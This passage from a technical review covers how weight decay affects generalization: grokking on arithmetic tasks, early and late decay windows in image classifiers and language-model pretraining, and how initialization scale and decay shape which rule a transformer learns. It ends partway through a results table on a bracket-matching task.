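In *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, Hwang and Park (2026) trained a two-layer network on modular addition without weight decay, and it reached perfect test accuracy. They argue that generalization comes from learning a task's symmetries, such as a + b = b + a, and that decay mainly simplifies the network's internal representation afterwards. Across 20 runs per task, networks generally reached perfect test accuracy once their answers to symmetric questions agreed closely enough.

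Their experiment shows that decay isn't necessary for generalization on this task. But they used 80% of the pairs for training, and Manir and Rupa report that networks trained on large fractions of the table generalize without the usual delay. With 80% of the pairs in training, a test pair such as (3, 5) has about an 80% chance that its mirror image (5, 3) is among the training pairs. A network that has learned only that order doesn't matter could answer most test pairs from memory, compared with about a fifth of them if 20% of the pairs were used for training. So the experiment doesn't show whether decay is necessary when the training set is small.

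According to Ootani, Prieto and colleagues found in 2025 that without regularization, rounding errors in the output layer can prevent grokking, and that a more stable output function fixes this. Some failures without decay may therefore come from numerical error, as the bfloat16 instability in language models does. Numerical error is unlikely to explain all of them, since the runs with a fixed weight norm also failed, and their outputs had less room to grow.

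Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, derived delayed generalization in a model without weight decay. One feature always gives the correct label but has a small amplitude s, while d features of pure noise can fit some of the n training labels by chance. The model multiplies the useful feature by the product of two weights, u and v, and each noise feature by a single weight. Training accuracy can be high early on because the noise weights adjust quickly. The product uv grows slowly at first because each factor learns at a rate proportional to the other and to s.

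If d is smaller than n, the noise features leave a share of about 1 − d/n of the squared labels unexplained. The remaining error drives the slow growth of the useful feature, on a time scale of roughly

1/(2s(1 − d/n))

In one of their experiments, with n = 400, d = 360 and s = 0.01, 10% of the labels' variation remained and the time scale was about 500 units of training time. A useful feature ten times as strong would cut the time scale to 50. The noise weights settle much faster, so the network generalizes late even at λ = 0.

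In this model, decay makes the delay longer. As in other models that multiply two weights, an L2 penalty on u and v can hold their product at zero. With the values above, this happens when λ is about 0.001 or higher, and the model reaches 95% test accuracy only if λ is below about 0.00017. Gning and Dohmatob trained a model at λ = 0.001, and it did not grok.

A delay alone therefore doesn't show that weight decay is at work. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found grokking in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method without layers. They also induced it on arithmetic tasks by adding inputs that carried spurious information.

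These results are compatible, because a network needs something to keep moving it towards the rule after it has fitted its training data. In the example with 101 weights, the training loss is flat between the memorized and general solutions, so only decay can move the network from one to the other. In Gning and Dohmatob's model, the remaining training error does this, and decay hinders it. In the modular-addition experiments with half of the pairs, removing decay at memorization stopped the transition for as long as the runs lasted, so decay was driving it. Within the useful range, stronger decay made the transition happen sooner.

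### From arithmetic to large models

These experiments differ from language-model training most in how often the data repeat. With 4,700 training pairs and batches of 512, the transformers in the λ sweep generalized after about 230 passes over the data at λ = 1, and about 1,400 at λ = 0.1. Most language models train on their text roughly once. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) argues that grokking therefore needs a new definition for these models, which also learn from mixed sources and are tested in many ways.

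In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) define the delay before generalization by how much relevant text a model has already seen. They tested models on pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar and found delayed generalization in five areas of grammar, so large models can show something similar to grokking. However, we can't infer the role of weight decay from the delay alone, because a weak but useful feature can also take a long time to learn without weight decay.

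Even in arithmetic, the effect depends on scale. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports that the range of model sizes that consistently grok narrows as p grows. For p = 193, 197 and 199, no model size tested showed a delay in all ten seeds.

The scaling with 1/(ηλ) is the result most likely to carry over to language-model training, because it depends on how quickly decay removes old weights, not on the details of addition. The value of λ and the sudden jump are much less likely to carry over. The closest match in language-model training is making many passes over a small data set. But Kim, Kotha and colleagues trained models this way for no more than 16 passes, and the benefit of strong decay was a lower final loss, not a sudden change from wrong answers to right ones.

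## Applying weight decay during only part of training

In the grokking experiments, networks did not go on to generalize when researchers removed weight decay right after memorization. Image classifiers, by contrast, can usually do without decay after the first part of training, and they benefit little from decay that starts later. In language models, a period of decay can raise the loss at first and lower it long after the decay has ended.

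### Early decay in image classifiers

Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks*, trained the convolutional networks ResNet-18 and All-CNN on the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 image datasets for 200 epochs. They applied weight decay only until a chosen epoch, only from a chosen epoch onward, or only during a 50-epoch window. When decay started very late, they trained for 50 more epochs so that the network could converge.

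Weight decay after about epoch 100 did not measurably improve accuracy, and All-CNN did better when decay stopped at epoch 75 than when it continued to the end. Starting decay late was much worse. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 had a test error of about 5% with decay throughout and about 7% when decay began at epoch 50. Applying decay only during the first 50 epochs worked almost as well as applying it throughout.

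These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that an L2 penalty helps by changing which solution has the lowest loss. A network generalizes well when decay stops at epoch 100 and worse when decay starts at epoch 50, even though only the second finishes training on the penalized loss. Weight norms changed clearly when decay started or stopped, so the weights had not simply stopped changing. A small final norm doesn't explain the results either, since decay from epoch 50 to 100 left smaller weights than decay from epoch 0 to 50 but gave lower accuracy.

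Golatkar and colleagues concluded that early training is a critical period, when decay steers the network towards a region with many good solutions. They also measured the Fisher information, which describes how strongly a network's predicted probabilities respond to small changes in its weights. The peak Fisher information during training correlated with test accuracy at 0.92, compared with 0.29 for the final value. This fits their view that the early phase matters most, though a correlation across runs can't show that the peak causes better generalization.

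### Timing or amount?

The learning rate η in these experiments started at 0.1 and fell by 3% per epoch. Each step shrinks the weights in proportion to ηλ, so early decay is also stronger decay. The share of the possible shrinkage that falls in the first 50 epochs is

(1 − 0.97⁵⁰)/(1 − 0.97²⁰⁰) ≈ 78%

The table compares this share, calculated from the learning rates, with the gain in accuracy that Golatkar and colleagues measured for ResNet-18.

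| Epochs with decay | Share of possible shrinkage | Gain over no decay (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | 78% | 1.92 |
| 25–75 | 37% | 1.39 |
| 50–100 | 17% | 0.24 |

The gain falls as the share falls, so these three windows can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of amount. The runs that stopped early have the same problem. Stopping at epoch 100 loses less than 5% of the possible shrinkage, so it's not surprising that accuracy hardly changed.

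However, decay alone would still shrink the weights to about a third of their size in the late window, between epochs 50 and 100. The experiment used λ = 0.0005, about 391 steps per epoch and a momentum of 0.9, which makes an L2 penalty act about ten times as fast as it would without momentum. Unlike weight decay, data augmentation (random crops and reflections of the training images) was about equally helpful at any point in training when applied for 50 epochs.

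Golatkar and colleagues saw the same pattern with a stepwise schedule that divided the learning rate by ten every 60 epochs, so the result doesn't depend on a smooth decline. But this schedule barely reduces the confound, because 75% of the possible shrinkage still falls in the first 50 epochs and only 21% between epochs 50 and 100. Two 50-epoch windows would get equal shrinkage only if both fit into the first 60 epochs, so the second would have to start by epoch 10.

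A constant learning rate could have separated the effect of timing from the amount of shrinkage, because every window would then shrink the weights equally. The researchers tried one, at 0.001, but the test error was almost twice as high as with the other schedules, and they called the result inconclusive. Raising the weight decay coefficient λ as the learning rate η falls would also equalize the shrinkage across windows.

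### Small weights outlast the decay

Bjorck and colleagues repeated the experiments with the same settings and added a third network, DenseNet-121, trained on Tiny-ImageNet. They found that the weight norm grows mostly at the start of training. Decay during the first 50 epochs prevents this growth, and the norm stays low after decay ends. If decay starts at epoch 50, the weights are already large and take many epochs to shrink. The lower learning rate must be part of the reason, since it has fallen to 22% of its starting value by epoch 50, which makes decay act 4.6 times more slowly.

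Bjorck and colleagues tested whether the timing of decay matters because it leads to larger relative steps. Using the norm-matching method of Zhang and colleagues, they trained networks without decay and rescaled the weights after every epoch to match the norms of runs with early, late or constant decay. The rescaled networks reached roughly the same accuracy as the runs whose norms they matched. The timing of decay therefore seems to matter in these classifiers mainly because it determines the weight norm, and so the relative step size, for the rest of training.

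A result from Golatkar and colleagues suggests that relative step size may not fully explain why the timing of weight decay matters. Decay between epochs 50 and 100 produced larger relative steps for most of the run than decay in the first 50 epochs, yet gave lower accuracy. They suggested that larger steps help only during the critical period. Across runs, the average effective learning rate over the first 100 epochs had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.85 over the last 100, but these correlations are too close to support much of a conclusion about timing. In both groups' experiments, early decay also beat late decay in networks without batch normalization, where the size of the weights can affect the output directly.

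Whether early decay helps may also depend on the data, because it has no growth to prevent if the weight norm doesn't grow early in training. When Bjorck and colleagues shuffled the labels, the norm stayed almost constant even without decay. With real labels, the weights that recognize dogs in one batch also help with dogs in the next, so increasing them lowers the loss. With shuffled labels, weights learned on one batch don't help on the next, and they mostly change direction.

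### Equal windows in language models

In *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining*, Arefin, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) largely avoided the learning-rate confound by keeping η at 0.01 for the first 90% of training. They then lowered it linearly to zero. They trained language models with 162 million to 3.4 billion parameters, using Muon for the hidden-layer matrices and applying weight decay only to those. Each update used about a million tokens, and most runs trained on about 20 tokens per parameter.

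In the 162-million-parameter model, a window of 320 updates at λ = 0.3 covers a tenth of training. Decay alone would shrink the weights to 38% of their size during such a window, whether it begins at the first update or at 60% of training, but the effect on the final loss depended on the timing. On educational web text, a window at the start lowered the final loss by 0.018 nats compared with no decay, one starting at 20% lowered it by 0.024, and one starting at 60% raised it by 0.006.

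With both 405 million and 1.4 billion parameters, applying weight decay only during a window at the start of training worked better than using no decay or the best constant λ the researchers tried. A window of the same length starting 60% of the way through training did worse than both. The table shows the final losses for windows that cover the first 10% of training.

| Parameters | λ in the window | Early window | No decay | Best constant decay |
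|---|---|---|---|---|
| 162 million | 0.3 | 3.371 | 3.386 | 3.377 |
| 405 million | 0.3 | 3.029 | 3.054 | 3.046 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.2 | 2.651 | 2.675 | 2.674 |
| 3.4 billion | 0.2 | 2.472 | 2.483 | 2.484 |

Most of these results come from single runs, but the compared runs shared their starting weights and data order. Repetitions also gave consistent results. Over five seeds at 162 million parameters, early decay lowered the loss by an average of 0.017 nats compared with no decay and 0.007 nats compared with the best constant decay. Over three seeds at 405 million parameters, it lowered the loss by between 0.025 and 0.026 nats compared with no decay.

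A late window leaves less training time afterwards, which could explain why it does harm. To check this, Arefin and colleagues compared the 405-million-parameter models 2,430 updates after each window had ended. Both early windows had already helped by then, and the late one still hurt. The comparison is imperfect because only the late window's 2,430 updates include the final drop in the learning rate.

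### How long the window should last

The length of the window mattered more than λ. In one set of runs, Arefin and colleagues kept λ at 0.3 and started every window at the first update. The table shows the change in final loss, in nats, compared with no decay.

| Share of training with decay | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 162 million parameters | – | −0.018 | −0.030 | −0.037 | −0.014 | +0.028 |
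| 405 million parameters | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.035 | −0.028 | +0.011 | +0.088 |

Weight decay with a λ of 0.3 is far too strong for a whole run but helps when applied only during the first fifth. The best window covered half of the smaller model's training and a fifth of the larger model's, or 1,600 and 1,620 updates respectively. The similarity may be a coincidence, because the tested lengths were far apart.

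At a fixed decay coefficient λ, longer windows also apply more total decay. To separate the two effects, the researchers trained a 162-million-parameter model for 16,000 updates under three schedules, in each of which decay alone would have shrunk the starting weights to about 12% of their size. The gain more than doubled as the window grew from 700 to 3,564 updates and λ fell from about 0.3 to about 0.06.

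Two schedules with equal total shrinkage shrink the starting weights by the same factor, but they can shrink later updates by different amounts. For example, an update made at step 2,000 keeps its full size with the short window, because decay has already ended. With the long window, 1,564 steps of decay remain, which shrink the update to about 40% of its size. Total shrinkage alone is therefore not enough to predict the final loss.

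### A benefit that appears late

The best schedule in the 16,000-update runs used λ = 0.15 for the first 44% of training. Arefin and colleagues applied it unchanged to the model with 1.4 billion parameters, which trained for 28,000 updates. When decay ended at update 12,320, the loss was 0.26 nats higher than in the run without decay (about 30% higher perplexity). The gap then closed slowly, and the loss fell below that of the run without decay at update 20,440, after 73% of training. The final loss was 0.0275 nats lower than without decay and 0.026 nats lower than with the best constant λ.

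With 3.4 billion parameters, the same schedule barely helped, lowering the final loss by 0.005 nats compared with the run without decay. Near the end of the weight-decay window, its loss was 0.385 nats higher than that run's, and it stayed lower only from about 94% of training, when the learning rate was already falling. Keeping the window at 12,320 updates instead of 44% of training lowered the final loss by 0.019 nats compared with no decay, the largest gain of the four early schedules at this size.

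### What the window leaves behind

Once decay ends, both runs follow the same update rule, so any lasting difference between them must come from their weights or the optimizer's running averages. Arefin and colleagues found that, in the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the weight norms at the end of the long window were only 12–16% of those in the run without decay. At the end of training they were still only 60–66%. These smaller norms keep the updates larger relative to the weights long after decay has stopped.

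A simple calculation shows why the deficit lasts. Let a be the length of an update divided by the weight norm. If there is no decay and successive updates have the same length, each step increases 1/a² by

1 + 2κ

where κ measures how far the update points along the current weights. It is zero when the two are at right angles. If κ is similar in both runs, 1/a² grows by the same amount in each, and the gap between them stays constant.

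Suppose 1/a² is 100 without decay and 36 after a decay window. The relative steps are then 1.67 times as large in the run that had decay. After both values grow by 300, to 400 and 336, that ratio falls to 1.09. Measurements at 162 million parameters were similar. From update 400 to 2,800, 1/a² grew roughly fourfold without decay, while the ratio of relative steps fell from 1.6–1.8 to about 1.1. The formula matched the growth in four of the six types of weight matrix and overestimated it in the other two.

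To test whether the larger steps cause the lower loss, the researchers used a version of Hyperball to train models with constant weight norms. They set the relative steps to those recorded in either the early-decay run or the run without decay. The early-decay steps gave a final loss 0.022 to 0.023 nats lower than the no-decay steps, compared with a difference of 0.017 nats between the original runs. Using the early-decay steps only after update 320 still gave 0.018 of a 0.022-nat gain, so most of the benefit came from steps taken after the decay window.

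In another test, at the end of the window, they rescaled the weight matrices of the model trained without decay to the norms of the early-decay model, and vice versa. Both models then continued training without decay.

| Final loss | 162 million parameters | 405 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No decay | 3.187 | 3.054 |
| Early decay | 3.169 | 3.030 |
| No decay, then early-decay norms | 3.170 | 3.032 |
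| Early decay, then no-decay norms | 3.186 | 3.047 |

Rescaling the model trained without decay once, to smaller norms, gave it 96% of the benefit of early decay at the smaller size and 91% at the larger (405 million parameters). Undoing the small norms in the early-decay model removed 97% and 71% of the benefit, respectively. The rescaling to smaller norms initially raised the loss by 0.06 and 0.17 nats, and the benefit appeared only with further training. The norms therefore explain most of the gain, although something else in the early-decay model also seems to help at the larger size.

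The Gram penalty, which discourages overlap between the columns of a weight matrix and also shrinks the weights, had a similar effect to weight decay. Applying it for a window at the start of training helped, but applying it for a window 60% of the way through hurt. Arefin and colleagues split the penalty's effect into a change in norm and a change in direction, both applied after the Muon update. The change in norm alone matched the full benefit, and the change in direction had no effect.

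These tests explain how a window of weight decay can affect training after it ends, but not why early windows help and late ones hurt. Larger steps are not always better, since continuing with λ = 0.1 after the window made the later steps even larger but reduced the gain from 0.017 to 0.007 nats. Raising the learning rate early in training doesn't replace the window either, because it increases the weight norms and so makes later steps smaller. All three runs with this change ended with a higher loss.

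### How much depends on the setup

The learning rate of 0.01 in the main experiments was too low. Without any decay, raising it to 0.04 lowered the final loss at 162 million parameters from 3.386 to 3.309, about five times the gain from early decay at 0.01. Some of this improvement came from faster learning in the embeddings and the output layer, whose learning rates also rose. With the learning rate tuned for each method, early decay still gave the lowest loss, but the better alternative was only 0.007 nats behind at 162 million parameters and 0.010 at 405 million. The researchers didn't repeat this tuning for the larger models, so part of their gains may also disappear at a better learning rate.

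Many developers use warmup, raising the learning rate gradually at the start of training, which weakens early decay. When warmup lasted for the first 10% of training and decay was applied only during that period, early decay tied with the best constant λ at 162 million parameters and still beat it at 405 million and 1.4 billion. Continuing decay beyond warmup restored a clear advantage of 0.021 nats at 162 million parameters and 0.025 at 405 million.

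With AdamW, early decay lowered the loss by about 0.016 nats at 162 million parameters but raised it by 0.011 at 405 million. The reported result for the larger model used a λ of 1.5, the smallest value tried, so weaker early decay might have helped. The AdamW runs also used a different learning rate from the Muon runs, and a warmup. The higher loss at 405 million therefore doesn't show that early decay works only with Muon, but there is little evidence yet that it works with AdamW in larger models.

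A lower validation loss didn't always improve performance on other tasks. The average accuracy over five tests of language understanding and common sense was as follows.

| Parameters | No decay | Constant decay | First-10% window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 405 million | – | 47.9% | 48.0% |
| 1.4 billion | 58.4% | 58.9% | 59.1% |
| 3.4 billion | 65.3% | 65.7% | 66.5% |

Early decay had a clear advantage over constant decay only in the largest model, which the researchers trained once per schedule. In that model, constant decay raised average accuracy slightly but also raised validation loss. Which schedule is better can therefore depend on the measure used.

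### Gradual schedules

Arefin and colleagues also tried phasing decay out gradually, with λ falling linearly from 0.3 to zero over the first 20% of training. This applies the same total shrinkage as a constant 0.3 over the first 10%, and it lowered the loss slightly, from 3.371 to 3.369 at 162 million parameters and from 3.029 to 3.026 at 405 million. Letting a weaker λ fall over the whole run was better still in the smaller model (3.367) but worse in the larger one (3.034). All of these schedules beat the best λ held constant throughout training. The differences among them are small, and the results are from single runs.

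Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026), in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, tested a smoother schedule with AdamW. For a run of T steps, they compared a constant coefficient of ω/T with

λ(t) = ω/(T/10 + t)

where t is the current step and ω is a constant. They define λ as the original AdamW paper does, so the base learning rate doesn't multiply it. The coefficient starts at ten times the constant value and falls to about 0.9 times that value by the end.

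The falling schedule is meant to make the weights average over more past updates as training proceeds. Leaving aside changes in the learning rate, the weights average over roughly the last 1/λ steps. With ω = 4 and 10,000 steps, the constant schedule averages over 2,500 steps throughout, or 25% of the run, which is close to the 22% that Bergsma and colleagues recommend at 20 tokens per parameter. The falling schedule averages over 250 steps at first and 2,750 at the end, so it discards early updates faster than later ones.

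Ferbach and colleagues trained models with 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter. The falling schedule reached a given loss with about 10% less computation, and the saving appeared to grow with model size. They used ω = 4 for both schedules in this comparison, so the falling schedule applied about 2.4 times as much decay in total (ln 11 times ω instead of ω), and more once we count the declining learning rate. The 10% saving therefore reflects both a different shape and a larger amount of decay. They also tried other values of ω for each schedule and found that the best one hardly changed with model size.

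In self-supervised vision training, where networks learn from images without labels, developers often do the opposite and raise λ during training. DINO, the best-known example, trains a network to match the outputs of a slowly changing copy of itself while λ rises from 0.04 to 0.4 along a cosine curve. *Augmentations vs Algorithms* (2024) reports that this schedule had a significant effect on performance and that no fixed λ performed as well.

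DINO's schedule is less of an exception than it looks, because the learning rate falls at the same time. If η falls along a matching cosine curve from its peak to zero, the shrinkage per step is proportional to

r(0.4 − 0.36r)

where r is the current learning rate divided by its peak. Ignoring warmup, this starts at 0.04, rises to 0.11 near the middle of training and then falls to zero. Decay is therefore strongest in the middle, not at the end. A constant λ of 0.13 would give the same total shrinkage but would apply most of it earlier.

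This still differs from the language-model results, where the strongest decay worked best near the start. The tasks, optimizers and learning-rate schedules differ, so neither result shows that the other decay schedule is wrong. It would help to test both on the same task with the same total shrinkage.

Some 2026 papers still increase weight decay during training, though often by less than DINO did. *Self-supervised pretraining for an iterative image size agnostic vision transformer* (2026) keeps DINO's increase in λ from 0.04 to 0.4. *HistoTx* (2026), which trains on microscope images of tissue, raises λ only to 0.2. *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations* (2026), which uses DINOv3's code, raises λ from 0.04 to 0.1 over the first 10 of 100 epochs and then keeps it constant. A constant λ is still standard for language models, as Ferbach and colleagues note.

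### Judging a schedule at the final training budget

A developer who compared the 1.4-billion-parameter runs when decay ended, or at any time before 73% of training, would have rejected the schedule that eventually performed best. That schedule probably trailed for so long partly because of noise. When decay ended, the weights were so small that an update of the same length was six to eight times as large relative to them as it would have been without decay. As the weights grow back, the relative size of the updates shrinks and the noise fades. This explanation fits the slow recovery, but Arefin and colleagues didn't test it directly.

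An early lead can be just as misleading. In 162-million-parameter models trained on four kinds of text, applying weight decay only during a short window beat a constant λ of 0.01, both when decay ended and at the end of training. Code had the largest advantage when decay ended, 0.120 nats, but this fell to 0.008 by the end of training, tied for the smallest of the four. The advantage for web text fell from 0.039 to 0.011 nats.

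Even comparing models after the same number of updates past their windows doesn't reliably rank the windows. At 405 million parameters, the model with the window at the start was ahead of the one with the window starting at 20% when each had trained for 2,430 updates after its window. By the end of the full run, the order had reversed. The comparison at the end of the run is the one that matters to a developer who plans to use the final model.

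The best constant decay to compare against also depends on the length of training. For the 162-million-parameter model, the best constant λ was 0.05 after 3,200 updates and 0.01 after 64,000. Han and colleagues also found that it fell in longer runs. At 64,000 updates, decay over only the first 10% of training still beat the best constant decay by 0.018 nats. A fair test therefore needs a separate full run for each candidate. Checkpoints from one long run can't replace shorter runs, because a window covering 10% of the long run would cover a larger share of a shorter one.

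## Which rule a transformer learns when several fit the data

Most of the comparisons so far used in-distribution (ID) test data. Such a test can't show which rule a network has learned if several rules give the same answer on every ID input.

Transformers can learn different rules from the same data, for example when turning English statements into questions. "The child will feed the dogs that can bark" becomes "Will the child feed the dogs that can bark?" A network could learn to move the first auxiliary verb to the front, or to move the auxiliary of the main clause. Both rules are correct for this sentence and for any number of others like it. They give different results for "The child who can swim will sleep": moving the first auxiliary gives "Can the child who swim will sleep?", while moving the main one gives "Will the child who can swim sleep?" Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in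 *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, examined 79 transformers that learned this task without weight decay and differed essentially only in their random seeds. All had perfect in-distribution (ID) accuracy. On out-of-distribution (OOD) sentences, some moved the first auxiliary and others the main one.

Only inputs on which the rules disagree can reveal the split, so a larger in-distribution test set would not have revealed it. Someone also has to decide which answer to those inputs counts as correct.

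### The anchor task

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, used a small arithmetic task to study such choices. (This is not the group that tested K-FAC.) Each input has nine tokens: a key number from 20 to 100, two letters directly after it, and six other numbers that the network should ignore. The letters, called anchors, stand for operations: a adds 5, b adds 1, c subtracts 2 and d subtracts 8. In the sequence

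23, a, b, 43, 46, 74, 54, 44, 72

the key is 23, so the answer is (23 + 5) + 1 = 29.

Four letters make 16 ordered pairs. Training covers 14 of them and leaves out (c, d) and (d, c), which form the OOD test. The ID test uses the same 14 pairs but puts key numbers in positions where they never appeared during training.

A network could store the total effect of each of the 14 pairs, or learn four operations and apply them one after the other. Both methods can give perfect ID accuracy. The correct total for the two missing pairs is −10, which none of the 14 training pairs has, so reusing a stored total always gives a wrong answer. The correct total can still be worked out from the training data. The pair (c, c) subtracts 4 and (d, d) subtracts 16, so c followed by d should subtract 10.

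In an earlier version of the study, *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions* (2024), Zhang, Lin and colleagues trained networks on a false total of −6 for one of these two pairs and left out only its mirror image. A network that ignores the order of the letters would answer −6 for the missing pair, and one that combines the operations would answer −10. Networks with small starting weights tended to answer −10, and those with larger ones −6. With very large starting weights, deep networks failed even on pairs seen in training. For each random seed, the researchers trained with nine learning rates and kept the highest accuracy for each answer, so the results show what a setting can achieve more than what it typically does.

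### Three phases

Complexity control, as Zhang and colleagues define it, means adjusting the initialization scale and the weight decay coefficient λ to influence how complex a solution the network learns. They drew the starting weights of a layer with d inputs from a normal distribution with standard deviation

d^(−γ)

where γ is the initialization rate. A higher γ means smaller starting weights. With 400 inputs, the standard deviation is 0.30 for γ = 0.2, 0.05 for the common choice of 0.5, and 0.008 for 0.8.

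The networks were ten-layer transformers with the GPT-2 architecture, trained on 900,000 sequences for 210 epochs. They passed through three phases as γ rose. The last column gives the γ values that produced each phase in a two-layer network with λ = 0.01.

| Phase | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | What the network seems to learn | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Poor | Poor | Individual examples | 0.2 |
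| 2 | Good | Poor | One mapping per pair of letters | 0.5 |
| 3 | Good | Good | One mapping per letter | 0.8 |

An in-distribution (ID) accuracy of at least 90% counts as good. At the commonly used γ of 0.5, the two-layer network was in phase 2, so a developer who checked only ID accuracy would have seen nothing wrong.

In phase 2, networks with larger starting weights treated (c, d) and (d, c) as unrelated. Those with smaller starting weights usually gave the same answer to both, though it was usually wrong. A network can therefore learn that order doesn't matter without learning what each letter does.

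Zhang and colleagues then varied λ as well, with three runs per setting. Raising γ and λ together moved networks from phase 1 towards phase 3. The first experiment, with λ fixed at 0.01, provides little evidence about the effect of decay. Its settings imply about 92,000 steps and a peak learning rate of 0.00015. If the optimizer multiplies λ by the learning rate, as PyTorch's does, decay alone would have shrunk the starting weights by only about 7%. With λ = 0.1, decay would have roughly halved the weights. The paper defines weight decay as an L2 penalty, but the networks were trained with AdamW.

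### What the networks compute

Zhang and colleagues cut selected attention connections in the two-layer networks and compared the outputs to see how the networks computed their answers. When they cut off the key number, only the pair of letters could affect the output. The outputs for different pairs overlapped in phase 1 but formed separate clusters in phase 2. With smaller starting weights, the clusters for mirrored pairs merged.

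Cutting off the second letter was more informative. The inputs (23, a), (27, b), (30, c) and (36, d) all give 28 after the first operation. In phase 3, inputs with the same intermediate result produced similar outputs, while in phase 2 they mostly did not. This is good evidence that phase 3 networks compute the intermediate number. The 2024 study found a matching difference in attention patterns, where networks that ignored order first combined the two letters and then added the key, while networks that answered −10 first brought the key to each letter.

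The phases also differed in condensation, the tendency of neurons' incoming weights to line up in a few directions. Zhang and colleagues measured the angles between neurons' weight vectors in the first layer's query matrix. The vectors pointed in unrelated directions in phase 1, clustered slightly in phase 2, and formed a few tight groups in phase 3. The stable rank of the same matrix fell from each phase to the next. In phase 3 the network's internal representations of numbers also formed a regular pattern, with steps of 3 and 4. All differences between the four operations are sums of these steps (e.g. 5 − 1 = 4 and 1 − (−2) = 3).

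Rescaling a matrix leaves both measures unchanged, so training must have created these patterns, not the small starting weights alone. The experiments don't establish whether the patterns cause good OOD accuracy. Condensation and stable rank correlate with it across networks with different γ and λ, but the researchers did not change the rank while holding everything else fixed. They did intervene by cutting connections, but to find out what a network represents, not to test which part of it produces the correct OOD answers.

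### Separating decay from initialization

Several of the group's other tests changed the size of the starting weights and the strength of decay together, so they don't show how much decay contributed. In SCAN, a network translates commands into actions. During training, "turn left" appears only by itself, and the OOD test puts it into longer commands. In COGS, a network works out the meaning of sentences, and the OOD test follows different rules of combination from the training data. On both tasks, small starting weights with strong decay beat large starting weights with weak decay at every training set size. With 20,000 training examples, both combinations exceeded 99% ID accuracy on COGS, but a considerable OOD gap remained.

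On PrOntoQA, a synthetic test of multi-step logic, one setting had γ = 0.5 and λ = 0.01, and the other had γ = 0.7 and λ = 0.1. The second setting has ten times the weight decay and, in a layer with 400 inputs, initial weights about 3.3 times smaller. Models trained with it learned faster and generalized better, but either change could be responsible.

In the addition task, networks add two numbers from 0 to 999. The test set contains every sum in which both numbers are between 400 and 600, about 4% of the million possible sums. Networks train on the rest, so they can't answer test questions by copying a nearby example. Small starting weights or strong decay generally led to good accuracy on the test set, while large starting weights or weak decay led to errors. The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning GPT-2. Fine-tuning starts from existing weights, so decay is the more likely cause there.

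In the 2024 study, Zhang and colleagues tested decay on the anchor task itself. They fixed γ at 0.5 in a three-layer network, left out both (c, d) and (d, c), and varied λ from 0.003 to 0.3 and the peak learning rate η from 0.00005 to 0.0006. Over nine runs per setting, accuracy on a missing pair rose with both λ and η. This is the most direct evidence in their work that decay helps a network learn the separate operations. Raising either one increases the total shrinkage, and ηλ is 1,200 times as large in the strongest combination as in the weakest. A higher learning rate also makes the relative steps larger, so its effect has more than one possible explanation.

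Without weight decay, small starting weights may not be enough for a transformer to learn a rule that generalizes. In *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*, Ali (2026) replaced the additions with random permutations, and networks without decay reached only 13–17% out-of-distribution accuracy at every initialization scale tried. However, Yao, Zhang and Xu (2025), in *An Analysis for Reasoning Bias of Language Models with Small Initialization*, report that smaller starting weights make language models favor reasoning tasks, while larger ones make them favor memorization tasks.

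In *Scalable Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning Ability of LLMs*, Hang, Yao and colleagues (2025) varied the two settings separately in 180-million-parameter language models trained on 40 billion tokens. The table gives the models' average benchmark scores.

| | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.3 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.8 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 30.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 | 31.4 | 31.8 |
| λ = 0.1 | 30.0 | 31.1 | 32.2 | 32.4 | 32.7 |
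| λ = 1 | 35.4 | 35.8 | 35.5 | 35.5 | 35.2 |

Raising λ from 0.1 to 1 improved the average by 2.5 to 5.4 points at every initialization rate. With λ = 1, the initialization rate hardly mattered. The weight norms also ended at similar small values, as one would expect if strong decay had removed most of the starting weights. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, models with λ = 1 scored 5.4–7.2%, while no model with λ at 0 or 0.1 scored above 2.8%.

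The group changed both settings together in its larger models. At 2.4 billion parameters, going from γ = 0.5 and λ = 0.1 to γ = 0.58 and λ = 1 raised the GSM8K score after fine-tuning from 52.8% to 63.8%. The change in γ only roughly halves the starting weights, while the change in λ makes decay ten times stronger, so decay probably accounts for most of the gain. Unlike the anchor task, though, these benchmarks don't hold out particular combinations of familiar parts. Strong decay may have produced better language models, for example through larger relative steps, without changing which kind of rule they learned.

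### Two rules for brackets

In the anchor task, the rule that needs the fewest separate mappings is also the correct one. Li and colleagues studied a case where this is less clear, in which networks read a string of up to 40 round brackets and label it true or false. Two rules fit the training data. Under the equal-count rule, a string is true if it has as many opening as closing brackets. The nested rule also requires that the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones at any point when reading from the left.

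Every training string and in-distribution test string satisfies both the equal-count rule and the nested rule, like "(())", or neither, like "(()". The out-of-distribution test has 1,000 strings, such as "())(", with equal counts but improper nesting. Li and colleagues score them by the nested rule, so a network that always follows that rule gets 100% and one that always follows the equal-count rule gets 0%. A score of 0% therefore means that the network consistently applied a different rule, not that it failed to learn one.

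They trained 270 small transformers with one to three layers and weight decay λ set to 0, 0.001 or 0.01, using 15 random seeds for each combination of settings. All networks reached at least 99% in-distribution accuracy.

| Layers | Without decay | With decay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 of 30 followed a first-symbol rule, the rest equal-count | All 60 followed equal-count |
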